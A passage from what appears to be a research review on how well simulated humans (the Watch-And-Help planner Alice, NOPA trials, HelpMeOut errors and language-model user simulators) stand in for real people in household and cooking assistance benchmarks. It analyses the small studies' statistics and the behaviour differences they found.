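Real people scored surprisingly low, with an average only somewhat above neutral. The same kind of animated figure acted out both sets of plans, and the researchers asked raters to ignore its body movements, so raters had little to help them tell a person from a program. Alice's score is therefore only weak evidence that she is lifelike. Each replay also received only about two ratings. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in average scores, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about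 0.2 points in Alice's favour to 0.9 points in favour of real people.

Both comparisons favor people, and the raters' comments suggest a reason. People's plans sometimes looked more efficient to them because people didn't search unlikely places or keep walking back and forth between rooms. Alice starts out treating every location as equally likely, so wasted steps of this kind are expected. The difference is probably real but small, and 30 tasks were too few to confirm it.

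### The same helpers with a different partner

In the third comparison, 12 people worked with three helpers from the original challenge. Two of them, HP and the Hybrid, inferred the goal from a recording, and the third was the random-goal helper. There were 90 trials, one for each helper on each of the 30 tasks. After every trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the helper knew the goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it to do its job.

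The helpers ranked in the same order with people as they had with Alice, and participants' ratings agreed with the objective scores. This is useful to researchers who want to know which of several helpers is better. But there were only three helpers, and anyone would have expected the random-goal helper to come last, so the comparison really tested only whether HP and the Hybrid would stay in the same order.

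Helpers don't always rank the same with simulated humans as with real people. In the trial of GOMA, a helper that mentioned random objects did slightly better than a silent one when paired with the simulated human, but not when paired with people.

*Watch-And-Help* also compares the cumulative reward each helper earned when working with people and when working with Alice. The difference was not significant for HP (p = .1) or the Hybrid (p = .62), but it was for the random-goal helper (p = .03), which did better with people. The published test statistics all have the same sign, so the other two helpers probably did slightly better with people too. They were not necessarily more helpful to people, though, because cumulative reward doesn't adjust for how fast the partner works alone, and people seem to be a little faster than Alice.

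### The fight over the wine glass

The random-goal helper did better with people because people could avoid conflicts with it. In one task, Alice wanted a wine glass on the dinner table, but Bob kept moving it to the dishwasher. The person who took Alice's place in that task left the glass until everything else was on the table.

Suppose Alice also needs two plates, each of which takes 20 steps to fetch, and that either agent takes eight steps to move the glass between the table and the dishwasher (these numbers are invented). Alice looks for an efficient order, so she goes after the glass first, since it is usually the nearest unfinished job. Each round, in which she moves the glass and the other agent moves it back, takes 16 steps. After 15 rounds, she has used 240 of her 250 steps and hasn't fetched a plate, so the episode will end in failure, with a reward of −1. A person who fetches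 both plates first and then the glass finishes in 48 steps, for a reward of 0.81.

Putting the glass on the table last works because the episode ends as soon as every condition in the goal is true, before Bob can take the glass away. If the glass goes there first, he has 40 steps in which to remove it. In a real kitchen, Bob could still put the glass back in the dishwasher as the person sat down to eat. The higher success rate with people therefore depends on both their sensible choice of order and the rule that ends the episode.

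Alice has no model of Bob's goal, so she doesn't predict that he will move the glass again. Putting it on the table first therefore seems as safe as putting it there last.

The statistical evidence for this difference is not especially strong. A common correction for testing three helpers lowers the significance threshold from .05 to about .017, which the p-value of .03 would not meet. But the problem would be expected from Alice's design and occurs in the replay, so the result is more believable than the p-value alone would make it.

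### What would get Alice out of the loop

Nobody has published a version of Alice that infers Bob's goal, so the requirements described here are inferred from how her planner works. She would first have to consider that Bob might want something different from her. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.1 that he wants the glass in the dishwasher and 0.9 that he shares her goal. Suppose also that the probability of him moving the glass off the table is 0.5 if he wants it in the dishwasher and 0.02 if he shares her goal. The probability that their goals conflict then rises to 0.74 after he moves the glass once and 0.99 after he does it twice.

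She would then have to use this belief in her planning. At present, the futures she simulates don't include Bob's actions. If they did, any future in which she dealt with the glass first would end with it back in the dishwasher, and her search could find that it was better to leave the glass until last. This wouldn't require a special rule for conflicts, but planning would be slower because each simulated future would need a prediction of what Bob would do.

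Bayesian Delegation wouldn't be enough here. The cooks use it to infer what a partner is doing, but they consider only ways of dividing up a shared recipe, so they could not infer that a partner wanted to take the dish apart.

A much simpler program, with no idea of Bob's goal, could also break the loop by putting off any job that somebody had undone twice. *Watch-And-Help* attributes people's success to their recognising the conflict, which is plausible, but the replay would look much the same if the person had given up on the glass for a while. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving Bob a goal that involved several kinds of dishes. Someone who had worked out that he was loading the dishwasher would expect him to take the plates too, before he had touched one, while someone following the simple rule would put off each kind of dish only after Bob had undone their work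 with it twice.

### What ten episodes can establish

Puig and colleagues ran a smaller study for the online version of the challenge. Ten people who had never used the system completed 40 trials, based on ten test episodes. In each trial, a person worked alone or with one of three helpers, without knowing which. One helper was NOPA, another followed the most probable goal, and the third followed a random goal. The helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the simulated human, and NOPA's performance did not differ significantly between the two (t(9) = 0.87, p = .40).

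This result does not establish that people and the planner are equivalent. The t-value is the observed difference divided by its standard error, so a t-value of 0.87 means the standard error is 1.15 times the observed difference. With ten episodes, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from −1.6 to 3.6 times the observed difference. If the observed difference in speedup were 0.1 (an invented figure), the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.36, or 0.16 in the opposite direction.

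The same calculation for the other comparisons gives these intervals:

| People compared with the planner | t | p | 95% interval, in multiples of the observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed alone | 1.63 | .11 | −0.3 to 2.3 |
| Rating for human likeness | 1.35 | .19 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| Reward with HP | 1.78 | .1 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| Reward with the Hybrid | 0.5 | .62 | −3.1 to 5.1 |
| Reward with the random-goal helper | 2.36 | .03 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
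| Performance with NOPA | 0.87 | .40 | −1.6 to 3.6 |

The table leaves out the signs of the t-values. Only the interval for the random-goal helper excludes zero, but every interval extends to at least 1.9 times the observed difference. *Watch-And-Help* concludes that working with Alice is generally comparable to working with people, which is a stronger claim than these tests support.

To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they could tolerate, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. Even detecting a difference would take many more trials. If the true difference for NOPA were as large as the observed one, a study would need more than a hundred episodes for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

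The speedups are also noisy, because the forty trials cover each of the ten episodes only once in each of the four conditions. If a slow participant did an episode alone, all three helpers would look good in that episode. Averaging over ten episodes reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. In the later trial of MindZero, students got about the same speedup as the simulated human, which is further encouragement, but that trial used only four tasks.

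### What participants could not do

The original experiments gave people nearly the same job as Alice. Participants saw the exact goal and had instructions to finish as fast as possible. They could see only what Alice could see, and they chose from the same objects and actions. They could also move with the arrow keys.

These restrictions make the comparison fair, since neither side has better information or a more capable body. But they also remove many of the ways people differ from planners. A person who can see the goal on the screen is unlikely to forget the forks, and someone in a hurry has no reason to wipe the counter in passing. People can't drop a plate if the menu has no such action. They also can't leave early, wrongly thinking they have finished, because the task ends automatically when the goal is complete.

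Participants could still decide where to search, what to do first and how to deal with Bob, and the differences appeared in these decisions. It is hard to know how many more would have appeared if people had been free to choose their own goals, work at their own pace and handle objects directly. *Habitat 3.0* (2023), a later household simulator, lets people control a character in virtual reality while working with a robot, which could remove some of the limits of a menu.

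### Slips and omissions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HelpMeOut* that household benchmarks, including Watch-And-Help, assume people carry out their tasks correctly. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who built the cooking games.) In their example, a person with a cognitive impairment makes instant coffee but never stirs it, then picks up a fork to add the sugar. She knows what she wants and hasn't asked for help, but she is making mistakes.

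Their benchmark has nine categories of error. Comparing some of them with Alice's behaviour shows how little room her tasks leave for mistakes.

| Error | Example | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Never stirring the coffee | Keeps every unmet condition on her list |
| Sequence | Buttering bread before toasting it | Has no required order to get wrong |
| Perseveration | Adding sugar again after doing something else | Stops when the count is right |
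| Tool substitution | Using a fork instead of a spoon | Uses no tools |
| Spatial misreach | Opening a cupboard the task doesn't involve and leaving with nothing | Does this whenever she searches in the wrong place |

The behaviour in the last row is a reasonable search for Alice, who doesn't know where everything is, and would be a mistake only for someone who does.

HelpMeOut's categories come from clinical tests of everyday action. *Cognitive neuropsychological and neuroanatomic predictors of naturalistic action performance* describes one of these, the Naturalistic Action Test, in which people make toast and coffee, wrap a gift, and pack a lunchbox and a schoolbag. Wang and colleagues based their error rates on studies of 130 people with dementia or a history of stroke or traumatic brain injury. They aimed for omissions to make up 44 per cent of errors.

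A program then generated the errors by giving each part of a task an activation level. The level starts at 0.48 and falls by a fifth with each further part, with some random noise added. If the level is below 0.3, the simulated person leaves that part out. Assuming that the first part starts at the full 0.48, the chance of omission is about 4 per cent for the first part and 47 per cent for the third. These settings represent someone with a serious impairment, not a typical adult.

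The benchmark is good evidence about the kinds of errors people make, but not about how often healthy people make them, because its designers chose to include errors in 60 per cent of its 20,000 episodes. Two clinical experts found most of the generated errors plausible, but the episodes contain no recordings of patients.

Obvious errors are probably uncommon when healthy people do short, familiar tasks. In *Subtle Inefficiencies in Everyday Tasks are Significantly More Frequent*, Mckniff, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) studied 74 healthy older adults and 15 with mild cognitive impairment as they prepared breakfast and lunch. Even people with mild impairment usually get near-perfect scores on such tests, so the researchers also counted inefficient reaching, touching and extra movements, which were more frequent in the group with mild impairment. A person who controls Alice from a menu can't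 make most of these movements, so a comparison with Alice wouldn't include them.

### Doing it differently without doing it wrong

Harmless variation in how people do a task may be a more common problem for an inverse-planning helper than people's errors. Healthy adults make tea in different ways, as *The tool in the brain* points out, and the order in which they add milk and sugar doesn't affect the result. In the tea-making task of *Effects of Stroke on Ipsilesional End-Effector Kinematics*, people could also add or leave out some steps and still make a cup of tea.

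A program that checks people's actions against its own plan can raise false alarms, as one of HelpMeOut's tests shows. The program was given the goal and used the same planner that had generated the correct episodes. It raised an alarm if the person's actions made its new plan longer, if an action was impossible or if the goal was unmet at the end. It gave false alarms in 62 per cent of correct episodes, because a valid way of doing a task is often not the shortest. NOPA can reject a correct goal for a similar reason.

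Human judges did much better. In a smaller sample, they flagged the right step in 73 per cent of the episodes that contained an error before the end, and raised false alarms in 17 per cent of correct episodes. On the full test set, the best trained program flagged the right step in 38 per cent of episodes with such an error, and raised false alarms in 12 per cent of correct ones. People seem to have a better sense of which departures from the usual routine matter.

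### People in a cooking simulator

Participants had more opportunity to make mistakes in a newer study, *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026). In it, 45 people cooked in a simulator inspired by *Overcooked*. Each worked with three assistants that could watch and give advice but couldn't touch anything. The study compared these people with simulated users, each a language model given a profile of skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance of interruptions. The assistant has to infer the user's skill and trust, while the simulated user decides whether to follow the assistant's advice.

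Participants prepared ingredients incorrectly, left out or repeated steps, and assembled dishes in the wrong order. The simulated users make the same types of error, but they follow a script. At a set point in the task, a program takes over the simulated user's actions and tells the language model that the error is a test of the assistant. This method reproduces the kinds of mistakes people make but doesn't explain when or why they make them.

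The scripts also include changes of mind, such as altering the recipe or stopping to do something else. The comparison with participants covers errors, communication and the effects of the profiles, so it doesn't show how often people change their plans while cooking. None of the household or cooking simulators provides much evidence on this.

The study scores how closely simulated users resemble participants on ten measures, with higher scores for a closer match:

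| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Asking for guidance | 0.98 |
| Length of remarks | 0.89 |
| Disagreeing with the assistant | 0.88 |
| Ignoring interruptions | 0.82 |
| Efficiency of actions | 0.82 |
| Accepting suggestions | 0.77 |
| Succeeding at the task | 0.56 |
| Frequency of speech | 0.05 |
| Responsiveness | 0.05 |
| Cooking several things at once | 0.00 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that simulated users reproduce most human behaviour, but there are important exceptions. Simulated users spoke to the assistant much more often than people did, possibly because the program kept prompting them to consider speaking. An assistant that learns about users from what they say would therefore have less speech to learn from in a real kitchen. The score of zero for cooking several things at once is less worrying than it looks, because the researchers were checking whether fast and cautious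 users differed in this respect, and among the human participants they hardly did.

The results also depend on which language model plays the user. With the same assistant and the same 90 episodes, the share of tasks completed in time was 28.9 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the user, 23.3 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, 21.1 per cent with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2.2 per cent with Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model. A low score can therefore come from a simulated user that follows its instructions badly, rather than from the assistant. The benchmark also includes 75 household scenarios in VirtualHome, but the study with participants covered only cooking.

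Larger studies outside the home have found similar problems with simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 language-model simulators. The simulators gave more positive feedback than people, and more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses online retail tasks, simulated users were more polite than people and asked more questions. Tests with them gave inaccurate estimates of how well the software performed with real users.

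A simulated person can also be consistent without being realistic. *PACT* (2026) uses simulated household members based on those in COOPERA, each with lasting traits and routines. Real participants could recognise the same simulated person across different activities, and match that person's behaviour to a description of their traits, more often than chance. This shows that the characters are distinct from one another, but a set of exaggerated stereotypes could pass the same test, perhaps more easily than real people would. The comparison of simulated intentions with those that real people recorded over several days is more relevant to realism, though it covers what people plan to do rather than how they do it.
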